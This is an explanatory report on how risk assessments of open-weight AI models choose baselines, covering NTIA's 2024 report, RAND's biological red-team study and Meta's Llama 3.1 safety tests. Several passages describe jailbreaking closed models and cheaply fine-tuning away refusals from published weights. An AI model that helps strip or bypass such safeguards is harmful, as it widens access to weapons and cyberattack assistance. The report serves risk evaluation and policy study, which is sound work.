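# Baselines in published risk assessments of open-weight AI models, 2024 to 2025

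## What a baseline does in a release assessment

A large AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training produces and which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and offers access through a website or a programming interface (an API). The developer or a partner runs the model, can monitor how people use it and can withdraw access. Other developers publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model, run it and modify it. These are called open-weight models, and they include Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

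Before publishing the weights of a capable model, a developer may assess what harm people could do with it. Governments and outside researchers make similar assessments, often after release. Nearly all of these assessments compare the model with a baseline, which is something else people could use, such as a search engine or a rival's model. The same test score can look alarming or harmless depending on the baseline, so a reader needs to know which one the assessor chose.

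The assessment matters more for open weights because the developer cannot take them back. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, points out that a developer can ask distribution platforms to stop further downloads, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted in its report on open weights that Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

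The developer also can't monitor use by default, because people can run an open-weight model on their own machines, on rented cloud computers or through a hosting platform. Some monitoring may still be possible, since a hosting platform knows which models it serves and could cooperate with the developer. The largest models also tend to need commercial data centres, where legal requests can have some effect.

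The model's safeguards are also weaker than they look at release. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) until it complies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one skilled team can strip the safeguards and republish the result for everybody else.

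### Marginal and absolute risk

Absolute risk is the risk a model poses at its level of capability, whatever else is available. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do. As a difference:

marginal risk = R(world with the release) − R(world without it)

R is the expected harm from some kind of misuse, such as cyberattacks, over some period. The world without the release still contains search engines, textbooks, other models, criminals' existing methods and existing defences. A baseline is a stand-in for that world, usually a much simplified one.

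Assessors have a practical reason to prefer estimating the difference from a baseline over estimating absolute risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that catastrophic outcomes are rare and depend heavily on context, so there is little evidence for estimating absolute risk. An assessor who cannot say whether the chance of an AI-assisted attack is one in a thousand or one in a million may still have grounds to say that one more model of the same ability barely changes it. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning outside the debate on open weights. It proposes comparing an AI system with the process it would replace in cases where nobody can establish the correct outcomes for either.

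*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason that is specific to open weights. Very little can be done once the weights are out, so the OpenAI researchers gave what they call differential harm more weight than in the company's earlier releases.

Marginal risk can be near zero even when absolute risk is high. If one freely available model can already help a novice build a weapon, a second such model adds little to a risk that is already high. Tse and colleagues therefore want two analyses before a release: a worst-case analysis of what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights, and a comparison with existing tools and closed models.

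Another problem is that assessors measure test scores rather than R itself, so a gap between two scores is only a proxy for a difference in risk. The test may cover a skill whose lack does not hold attackers back. Kapoor and colleagues raise this concern about biological weapons, where access to information might not be a major barrier.

Nor does an equal score imply that a release adds nothing. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which a company could weaken its safeguards to a rival's level without raising the risk of misuse, given two equally capable models:

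- bad actors know about the rival's model;
- they can switch to it with little friction;
- they gain nothing from using both models together.

They rate the first two as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold. They discuss safeguards rather than weights, but the conditions seem to apply to weights too. A well-known, easy-to-run release could reach people who would never have found an obscure model with the same score.

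### Six candidate baselines

| Baseline | Question an assessor can answer with it |
|---|---|
| Web search and books | Does the model help people beyond what they could find without it? |
| Older or smaller models | How much has AI added since some earlier point? |
| The best existing open model | Does the release offer anything that people cannot already download? |
| The best closed model as served | Does it offer more than a service with working refusals and monitoring? |
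| The best closed model with refusals removed | Does the model's capability exceed that of the closed frontier? |
| The same model kept closed | What does publishing the weights add to offering the model as a service? |

Web search is the lowest of the six baselines. Amazon's safety framework, in an excerpt that Williams and colleagues reproduce, refers to uplift beyond publicly available research or existing tools "such as internet search". Uplift means the improvement in people's performance on a task when they have the model. Trials with an internet-only control group, like the one Meta ran for Llama 3.1, measure uplift against this baseline. Microsoft's framework sets a higher baseline because it counts currently available open-weight models among the existing tools.

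*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. A post-AI baseline rises as models improve, so small margins can add up. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that five releases in a row each score 3 points above the best open model before them. Each assessment reports a margin of +3, but the fifth model scores 15 points above the best open model that preceded the first release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It also notes that a developer that holds to a fixed standard may fall behind others who proceed with less stringent safeguards, and it does not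 settle which approach is better.

Closed models are difficult to use as a baseline because assessors must decide what attackers can really get from them. A closed model as served refuses some requests, and its provider can ban accounts. How much protection this gives is an empirical question, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are intrinsically safer, because API safeguards have proved fallible. Wallace and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version of OpenAI's o3, with refusals removed, as an upper-bound proxy for what an adversary could achieve by jailbreaking (tricking a model past its refusals) or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. The public cannot use that version. Treating it as already available amounts to assuming that the safeguards on closed models give no protection, which makes the marginal risk of an open release look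 smaller.

Outsiders often cannot choose between these two baselines, because they can test only the model as the developer serves it. *AI Companies Should Report* (2025) recommends that developers disclose to approved government bodies a model's capabilities both before and after mitigation.

The baseline that most closely matches the release decision is the same model kept closed. Both versions have the same capabilities, so the comparison isolates the effects of openness, which are lost monitoring, removable safeguards and wider access. Capability benchmarks can't measure these effects because both versions would score the same, so the assessor has to judge how well the closed version's safeguards would have worked. A developer can collect some evidence by offering the model as a service first. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025)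 recommends publishing the weights only after a closed or restricted release has run for long enough without substantial harms.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a test scores some dangerous skill from 0 to 100, and a developer wants to publish a model that scores 45. People with web search alone score 20, the best existing open model scores 42, and a closed model with its refusals removed scores 50. These figures are invented.

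| Baseline | Baseline's score | Margin of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20 | +25 |
| Best open model | 42 | +3 |
| Closed model without refusals | 50 | −5 |
| Best open model after fine-tuning | 47 | −2 |

An assessor could make three true statements about the same model. The top row supports reporting a large increase in what people can do, the second "a slight advance on existing open models", and the third "below the frontier".

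The bottom row changes the elicitation, which is the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full capability, through fine-tuning, tools or prompting, for example. Fine-tuning the older open model raises its score from 42 to 47, so the new model's margin falls from +3 to −2 even though the new model has not changed. If the testers also fine-tune the new model and it gains 5 points too, it reaches 50, level with the closed model, and its margin over the older model returns to +3.

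An assessor chooses a comparator and decides how much effort to put into eliciting each model's capabilities. If the comparator gets too little effort, the release looks riskier than it is. Under-testing the new model makes the release look safer, which is the worse error for open weights because outsiders can supply the missing effort after the release, when the developer can no longer respond. Tse and colleagues want developers to simulate tampering for a related reason, which is that ordinary tests of inputs and outputs give only a lower bound on a model's worst-case behaviour. "Equal" elicitation is also ambiguous. It could mean using the same data and computing budget for both models or getting the best possible performance from each, and the two can give different results.

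Small margins also need error bars. If the invented test had 100 questions, each marked right or wrong, the standard error of each model's score would be about 5 points. Neither +3 nor −2 would be good evidence of a difference, but +25 would.

### The framework of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues

Kapoor and colleagues published their framework in February 2024, and NTIA adopted its marginal-risk approach that July. Kapoor and colleagues adapted the framework from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. An analyst applies the framework to one kind of misuse at a time, in six steps. The paper's two worked examples are automated detection of software vulnerabilities and digitally altered intimate images made without the subject's consent.

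1. **Threat identification.** The analyst names the misuse, how it would happen, who would attempt it and with what resources. For vulnerability detection the actors range from lone hackers to states. For the images they are mostly individuals, some of them in online groups, who target people they know or public figures.
2. **Existing risk, without open models.** Attackers have long used automated tools to find software flaws. Photoshop has long served to fake intimate images, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women using earlier techniques.
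3. **Existing defences, without open models.** Defenders can run the same vulnerability tools and patch what they find, and companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Against the images, the main defence is removal by the platforms where they circulate.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with open models. A closed provider could monitor for it, but would struggle to tell an attacker from a legitimate security tester. With the images, people had already fine-tuned open models to depict specific individuals, non-experts could use the results, and there were documented victims.
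5. **Ease of defending against new risks.** Language models can also help defenders find flaws. Stopping the spread of image models is generally not feasible when many of them run on a phone or laptop, though action against models tailored for abuse, and against distribution of the images, is.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The cybersecurity analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools, and that better models do not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

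The paper rates the marginal risk as low in the first case and considerable in the second. The low rating applies to the models of early 2024 and holds only while the assumptions in step 6 remain true.

The baseline in this scheme is a description of a whole situation, including its defences, rather than just a score. The analyst describes this situation in steps 2 and 3, before looking at what the open model adds. In step 4, the analyst may also use a hypothetical baseline, such as releasing the same model through an API, provided they examine how well the API's defences would work.

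The paper checks seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and finds six incomplete. It describes those six as insufficient on their own to show an increased marginal risk, not as flawed. In a summary of the paper, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) singles out an MIT study as a cautionary example of leaving out closed models and web search. Tse and colleagues write that most current evaluations still fail to measure models systematically against such baselines.

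The paper acknowledges limits to its framework. The framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, so it cannot by itself settle whether to publish. It covers only known kinds of misuse. It can show where developers and online platforms would need to act together, but it cannot make them do so. It also leaves the choice of baseline to the analyst, since the paper defines marginal risk relative to "pre-existing technologies, closed models, or other relevant reference points".

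## NTIA's three-part comparison, February to July 2024

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about models with widely available weights, and to report to the President on their risks, benefits and possible regulation. NTIA, part of the Commerce Department, did this work. The order dealt with "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model still meets the definition if its developer has trained it to refuse such tasks.

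NTIA opened the consultation on 21 February 2024 with a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It already raised the main baselines there, asking how the security risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and with those of other software and information resources. It also asked how long open models take to match closed ones. The agency received 332 comments and published its findings in July as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

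Commenters generally agreed that the agency should look at marginal risk. Note 30 of the July report quotes 17 of them, and the baselines they asked for overlap without being the same:

- Meta wanted a comparison with pre-existing technologies and with closed models.
- GitHub named closed models, books and internet search.
- The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, named closed models, the internet, and smaller models that carry similar risks but whose spread would be much harder to control.
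- Bommasani and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the framework described above, named closed models "or preexisting technologies like search engines".

Some of these commenters had a stake in openness. Meta publishes weights, and Databricks, an AI and data company, argued that developers should be free to publish weights even for frontier models. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which warned NTIA about open biological models, also endorsed the comparison with existing technology. In its conditions, NTIA added a baseline that the quoted passages don't explicitly mention: open-weight models already in circulation. Microsoft's phrase "existing systems" could include them, however.

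### The three conditions

For a risk or benefit to count as marginal in the report, it must meet three conditions:

1. **Closed models.** The risk must differ in magnitude between dual-use models with widely available weights and "such models without widely available weights".
2. **Other technology.** The risk must be greater than the risk from non-AI technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the order's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
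3. **Weights already released.** The risk must come from future open-weight models, over and above those that people can already download.

The condition on released weights exists because a restriction works best on models that have not yet been released. NTIA considers this condition most relevant to policies that would restrict weights, so it could apply less strictly to milder measures.

If R(new) is the risk from the new open-weight model, and the other terms are the risks from the three baselines, then meeting all three conditions means:

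R(new) > max[R(closed models), R(other technology), R(weights already released)]

A risk that exceeds the highest of the three baselines also exceeds the other two, so the test amounts to a comparison with the highest one. In the invented example above, the closed model without refusals scored 5 points higher than the new model. If the scores measured risk and attackers could get past the closed model's refusals, the new model would have no marginal risk under NTIA's test, even though it scored far higher than web search.

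NTIA's general definition of marginal risk is easier to meet than its three conditions. It covers the additional risk compared with closed models "or" with other technologies, and it omits the comparison with weights already released. A reader who relies on the definition alone can therefore reach a different conclusion from one who applies the conditions. The same test applies to benefits, so a benefit that closed models also provide does not count as marginal.

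Under the clause about smaller models, improvements in small models raise the baseline for large ones, which is odd because the small models are also open and pose risks of their own. NTIA notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which is too small to meet the order's definition, outperforms the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues had rated the marginal risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent as considerable, but people make such images with models well below 10 billion parameters, so a strict reading of the clause would exclude much of that risk. NTIA discussed the images anyway, so it doesn't seem to have applied its conditions mechanically.

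### Which closed model?

The closed-model condition is ambiguous. "Such models without widely available weights" could mean the same model kept behind an API or closed models in general, including a rival's.

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that has some dangerous ability but is weaker than the best closed models. The release would probably meet the condition when compared with offering the same model as a service, because users who have the weights can cheaply remove the model's refusals. NTIA cites an experiment in which removing the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 13B cost less than $200. The release might not meet the condition when compared with the best closed models, because an attacker who can jailbreak one of those already has a more capable model.

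The report supports both readings. Its general definition refers to "non-open foundation models" as a class, and the agency called for research comparing jailbreaking closed models with modifying open ones. Elsewhere the agency compared direct access to weights with API access, where a provider can screen what users send. That comes closer to comparing one model under two forms of release.

The same-model reading fits the policy question better, because the developer could still offer the model as a service under a restriction on publishing its weights. A rival's closed model would be available with or without the restriction. NTIA did not choose between the readings, and its findings on biological weapons made the choice less urgent.

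### Biology and the internet baseline

NTIA's *Public Safety*, the chapter on weapons and cyberattacks, argues that open weights might increase the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because more people can get access to the model and modified versions can spread without the developer's knowledge. It also claims that no model at the time, open or closed, offered uplift on tasks related to these weapons over information publicly available on the internet.

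If that is right, the choice of closed model no longer matters. A risk has to meet all three conditions to count, and a model that adds nothing beyond what is on the internet fails the condition on other technology. Comparison with the internet, the weakest baseline, was therefore enough to decide the biology case, even though the test as a whole requires comparison with the strongest.

The evidence for the claim is thin. Its only endnote gives a counterpoint, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Slightly earlier in the chapter, the agency describes the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines as "unclear". The only trial of uplift cited in that part of the chapter, in nearby notes, is a red-team study (an exercise in which researchers play the attackers) from RAND, a research organisation.

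### The RAND red-team study

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether language models available in summer 2023 helped people plan a biological attack. In the main comparison, 12 teams of three researchers played malicious groups in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and a model called LLM A, and a third had the internet and LLM B. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work at most 80 hours.

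Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They discussed their disagreements at a two-day meeting before giving final scores. The main measure, viability, was the geometric mean of a plan's biological and operational feasibility, so a very low score on either one kept viability low.

| Access | Teams | Mean viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
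|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Internet and either model | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and no plan scored in the scale's "satisfactory" range. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models could usefully assist with, but they did not measure how far beyond it was.

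With 12 teams, the study could detect only a large effect. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the overall difference, so the models could have modestly helped the teams or distracted them and hurt their performance. The researchers thought the make-up of a team probably mattered more than access to a model.

Results from three extra teams, all with access to a model, suggest the same conclusion. Two teams with little experience of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. A team skilled at jailbreaking scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. However, fewer experts scored that team's plan, and it did not go through the final adjudication, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The chat logs suggested that the team succeeded by reading the scientific literature carefully. Neither kind of team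 had an internet-only counterpart, so their scores don't measure what the models added.

Refusals are the bigger problem for a decision about open weights. LLM A declined to answer many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. The teams had guidance on jailbreaking, but none had a model with its refusals trained away, which an attacker can make from published weights. The study may therefore have understated what an open-weight model could do. But LLM B answered more willingly and its teams scored lower, so refusals probably don't explain the whole result.

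Four months before NTIA's report came out, Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating the study as conclusive, because the sample was small and the researchers had not named the models and had tested only planning. He made similar points about an OpenAI experiment that found "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4. Critics of that experiment objected to a statistical correction, without which the effect would have been statistically significant. NTIA's claim of no uplift is stronger than OpenAI's wording, and NTIA does not mention the experiment in its notes to that part of the chapter.

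Like Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA doubted that information is the main obstacle, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. A later RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), disputes the weight that safety assessments give to tacit knowledge, or skill that people supposedly can't learn from written instructions. It argues that language models can describe much of what makes a technical project succeed. If it is right about newer models, comparing a model with the internet is no longer enough to judge its risk, and it matters again whether the baseline is a closed model or an open one.

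### Cyberattacks

NTIA called the marginal risk for cyberattacks unclear and expected it to vary with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skill. Its baseline combined free hacking tools such as Metasploit, closed models that can find software flaws, and a long trend towards easier access to such tools. The agency also repeated a point from Kapoor and colleagues, that hackers may not want to spend time and money adding open models to methods that already work.

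Phishing and other social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) looked like the most significant near-term use. The chapter reports that Llama 2 may have helped attackers obtain employees' login details. It also suggests that attackers may find it more feasible to modify an open model than to get past a closed model's safeguards. That would count towards the closed-model condition, but no experiment in the chapter measures the difference. Open weights would probably have looked riskier compared with closed services than they did compared with existing hacking tools, and NTIA had no numbers for weighing the two comparisons.

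### From uncertain evidence to monitoring

NTIA considered three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the models and preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring and advised against restrictions for the time being. It found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate.

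That finding by itself supports neither restriction nor release. The recommendation also depends on who bears the burden of proof, and the agency put it on those who want restrictions. It wrote that limits on access would burden developers and users of open models and "should require significant evidence of risk". A ban would also prevent researchers from gathering the missing evidence. Someone more worried that a release cannot be undone could accept the same evidence and ask the developer to show that publication is safe.

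NTIA's monitoring plan had three steps: collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds, and act if marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits. The plan included tracking the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Commenters' estimates of this lag ranged from about six months to a year and a half, but Meta thought no general estimate was possible.

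If closed models already have a dangerous ability, the risk of releasing an open model with that ability is less likely to count as marginal under NTIA's three conditions. For monitoring, NTIA also treated the ability as a sign that open models might soon have it. It therefore wanted audits of closed models, especially those more capable than the best open ones.

An appendix illustrates the procedure for weapons, without proposing actual thresholds. Evaluators would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials from a supplier under no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either certain models or the materials. These indicators mostly measure absolute risk, although experts would also consider how much assistance the model adds.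 NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It used the marginal comparison to avoid treating open models more harshly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. The conditions are therefore of limited use to a developer deciding whether to publish a model.

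The other caution is that researchers mostly study models that are already out, which tells them about the baseline but little about what a future release will add. NTIA accepted that the evidence for restricting models might arrive only after their release. Testing closed models in advance reduces this problem as long as a capability appears in a closed model first.

### Reception and aftermath

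Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had submitted comments, welcomed the recommendation and said concrete evidence did not support many of the arguments for restriction. *Doomsday Isn't Coming, But Politicization Might Be*, a post in the newsletter From the New World, praised the marginal approach as realistic. In September 2024, TechFreedom (2024), a technology policy think tank, cited the framework in its comments on draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

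Other writers have criticised marginal risk as a standard without addressing NTIA's version. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, asks "since when is 'everyone else is doing it' an OK excuse?" The post accepts that excuse in some cases, but not when lives are at stake, and adds that using it undermines cooperation to avoid building dangerous systems at all. NTIA's caution about equally unsafe systems partly answers the moral objection. The objection about cooperation is harder to answer, because NTIA's condition on released weights takes every earlier release as given.

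Williams and colleagues describe how standards could erode when companies measure themselves against competitors. One company lowering its safeguards could prompt many others to do the same at once, or the "risk creep" described above could go unnoticed. They also point out that accidents, such as harm from bad health advice, are likely to increase with the number of users. They write about company policy, but the condition on released weights seems open to the same objections.

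President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. Section 4.6 had asked only for a consultation and a report, which NTIA had already delivered, so the revocation lifted no restriction on open weights, but it weakened the basis for monitoring. As Mouton and colleagues describe, the order had required companies deploying the most advanced systems to test them for biological and nuclear risks and report the results to the government.

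From September 2025, government testers compared DeepSeek's models with American ones, which put part of the monitoring idea into practice. But MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the administration's later voluntary safety review of AI models apparently leaves out open-weight models, and argues that it should cover them.

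## Llama 3.1 compared with web search, July 2024

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, the same month NTIA published its findings. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta judged that it performed about as well as leading models such as GPT-4 across a variety of tasks. Two papers with that date describe the safety tests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is by Meta's Llama team, and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) covers cybersecurity in more detail.

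Meta ran two trials with human participants, one on chemical and biological weapons and one on hacking. Web search was the baseline in both. Meta also compared Llama with rival open and closed models, but only in automated tests.

### The chemical and biological trial

Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack, from acquiring an agent to delivering it. (RAND had given its teams seven weeks.) The members of each team were either both low-skill, with no formal training, or both moderate-skill, with some formal training and practical experience in science or operations.

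The control teams could use only the internet. The other teams had the internet and Llama 3, with either 70 billion or 405 billion parameters. Meta connected the model to web search and code-execution tools and gave it hundreds of relevant scientific papers. The trial therefore compared web search with a small system built around Llama. The papers should have made uplift easier to find, which supports Meta's result.

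Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored the plans on four stages of an attack, using measures such as scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and probability of success. Meta put the scores through a Delphi process, in which experts revise their judgements after seeing their colleagues' judgements, and combined them into one score per plan.

Meta found no significant uplift. The result was the same when it analysed the two model sizes separately, and when it did the same for the chemical and biological scenarios. It concluded that there was a low risk that releasing the models "will increase ecosystem risk related to biological or chemical weapon attacks".

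"Ecosystem risk" seems to mean risk in the whole world, so Meta's conclusion is a claim about marginal risk. GPT-4 and several capable open models were already available in July 2024, but the trial included none of them. The comparison with the control group therefore cannot directly support the whole conclusion.

The statistics are also hard to assess. Meta did a preliminary study with a power analysis, which it said ensured a sufficient sample. Power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size, so a sample can be sufficient for a large effect and far too small for a modest one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not give the effect size Meta had in mind, the number of teams, the mean scores or a confidence interval. Mouton and colleagues had published such figures for their 12 teams, so readers could work out how much uplift the study could not rule out. Nobody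 outside Meta can do that for Llama. The separate analyses don't help much, because each used only some of the teams and so had less power than the whole trial.

### The hacking study

Sixty-two Meta employees volunteered for the hacking study. Half were experts in offensive security, which means attacking systems to test them, and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour attacking a practice system on Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service, with web search but no language model. Each then spent an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with both web search and Llama 3 405B. Wan and colleagues counted the attack phases each person completed, such as mapping the network or exploiting a flaw, and measured how long the phases took.

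| Group | Phases completed with Llama | Time per phase with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 31 novices | 22% more | 9 min 12 s less |
| 31 experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s less |

Neither difference in completed phases was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge, even with Llama. Some novices reported less mental effort and felt they learned faster. The experts were less impressed, and one said the AI was "as bad as I am" at these challenges.

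Every volunteer did the search-only challenge first, so the study mixed the effect of Llama with the effect of an hour's practice. Practice would have made Llama look more useful than it was. Wan and colleagues also mention two problems that would have made it look less useful. Some volunteers may have felt rushed because the Llama stage ran into their meetings, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted to give observers the complete output. The data can't show whether these problems outweighed the effect of practice. Meta could have balanced out the effect of practice by having half the volunteers start with Llama.

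Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the study could detect only large effects. They call any benefit for novices "marginal and inconsistent", while *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports "insignificant uplift" for both groups, which readers could easily take to mean that the uplift was tiny. A 22% gain may be noise, or it may be a real gain that 31 people were too few to confirm.

### Automated tests against other models

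Wan and colleagues compared Llama with rival models in tests that needed few or no human participants. The table gives average scores from two of these tests.

| Model | Weights | Simulated phishing (out of 5) | Small exploitation challenges (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Closed | 3.98 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2 72B | Open | 3.52 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | Open | 2.95 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 405B | Open | 2.60 | 0.49 |
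| Mixtral 8x22B | Open | 1.68 | 0.35 |
| Gemini Pro | Closed | – | 0.29 |

In the phishing test, each model tried to persuade a simulated victim to compromise security, such as by downloading malware, in 250 test cases. Llama 3 70B played the victim and also judged the attempts, including its own. Four people then rated ten cases per model without knowing which model had produced them. They scored Llama 3 405B at 2.62 and GPT-4 Turbo at 2.90, and their ratings correlated strongly with the automated ones. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama was unlikely to pose a greater risk to third parties than the open and closed alternatives.

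The baseline in this test was other models, and that choice supports Meta's conclusion. The testers used a helpful-only version of Llama, trained not to refuse, but apparently used the other models as released. GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen 2 scored higher than Llama, even though any refusals would have lowered their scores.

In the exploitation challenges, the models had to find inputs that would break small, deliberately flawed programs. Llama 3 405B scored highest, about 22% above GPT-4 Turbo. Nearly all of that lead came from one of the six types of challenge, SQL injection, an attack on databases, where Llama scored 0.77 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.24. Both models averaged about 0.44 on the other five.

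Llama did better on this test than every open and closed model Meta tried, so a baseline of existing models would have shown a positive margin. Wan and colleagues did not regard the result as a breakthrough, partly because they had seen no evidence that any AI system outperformed traditional non-AI tools and manual techniques at finding and exploiting flaws in real-world programs. NTIA's conditions would lead to the same conclusion, because conventional software and the people who used it set the highest baseline for this skill in 2024.

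Meta also had Llama attempt a simulated ransomware attack on its own. The model found open ports and network services but failed to exploit any of them. The testers did not fine-tune it or try more advanced prompting, and they warned that malicious users who put in more effort might get further.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also compares how often Llama, two closed systems and one other open model give answers that break Meta's safety policies. The paper does not name the competitors because outsiders could not reproduce Meta's internal tests. Llama did well, particularly with Llama Guard, a separate filter that Meta released alongside it. But this test measures safeguards, which an attacker with the weights can remove. Wan and colleagues recommend Llama Guard to the cloud companies that host the model, but this does nothing about people who run their own copies.

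### What an internet-only control measures

Let S stand for the average score of people who have a given set of tools. Two different quantities could then go by the name of uplift:

uplift over search = S(search + Llama) − S(search)

uplift over existing models = S(search + Llama) − S(search + existing models)

Meta's human trials estimated the uplift from Llama 3.1 over web search. To estimate uplift over existing models, Meta would have needed a control group using a model such as GPT-4 or the best open model of the time.

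Llama's uplift over search is larger than its uplift over existing models if those models help people at all. A convincing finding of no uplift over search would therefore also show that Llama adds nothing for people who have both a search engine and GPT-4. A positive result would have left that second question open. Suppose the Llama teams had scored 20 points more than the control teams. If teams with GPT-4 would also have gained 20 points, the release would have added nothing to what people could already do with a closed model. If they would have gained only 5, it would have added 15. Meta can't fairly be accused of picking a flattering baseline, because it is harder for a model to look harmless when compared with search than when compared with existing models.

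The choice works in Meta's favour only if the zero is real, though, and a non-significant result does not establish that. For two groups of n teams each, whose scores vary with standard deviation σ, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of

2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

A trial with 10 teams in each group can reliably detect only very large effects, of about 1.25 standard deviations or more. With 50 teams in each group, the threshold is 0.56 standard deviations. To show that uplift is negligible, researchers have to decide beforehand how much uplift would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that amount. Meta published no such interval for either trial.

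If the trials missed an effect, the choice of baseline matters. Llama 3.1 405B was about as capable as GPT-4 overall, so a comparison with closed models would probably still have shown little added capability. A comparison with the open models already available for download might have shown more. Meta ran no chemical or biological tests comparing Llama 3.1 with either group.

An internet-only control, like a capability benchmark, cannot measure the effect of publishing the weights, because the teams would have scored the same using Llama through an API.

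### Which version did Meta test?

Three days after the release, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy (2024) objected in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* that, as far as it could tell, Meta had tested only the safest version of the model for catastrophic risk. Meta had fine-tuned that version to avoid dangerous behaviour. Like NTIA, the group pointed to how cheaply researchers had stripped the safeguards from Llama 2, and it saw no evidence that Meta had checked whether Llama 3.1 could help with biological weapons once its safeguards were gone. It called Meta's testing "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". The post includes no reply from Meta.

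The objection does not apply to Meta's phishing test, which used a helpful-only model. It is stronger for the two human trials, because neither paper mentions a helpful-only version when describing them. Wan and colleagues describe the hacking results as applying "without guardrail mitigations", but they mean add-on filters such as Llama Guard, and removing a filter does not remove refusals that the model learned in training.

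If Llama refused some requests in the chemical and biological trial, the result has the same weakness as RAND's and may understate what people could do with a modified copy. A better control group would not fix this, because the refusals would have affected only the group using Llama. OpenAI later fine-tuned gpt-oss to simulate misuse before releasing it, which went further than the Center for AI Policy had asked.

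### Dialogues without a control group

Brent and McKelvey, whose RAND paper disputes the importance of tacit knowledge, held dialogues with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They judged that the models gave accurate instructions and guidance, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

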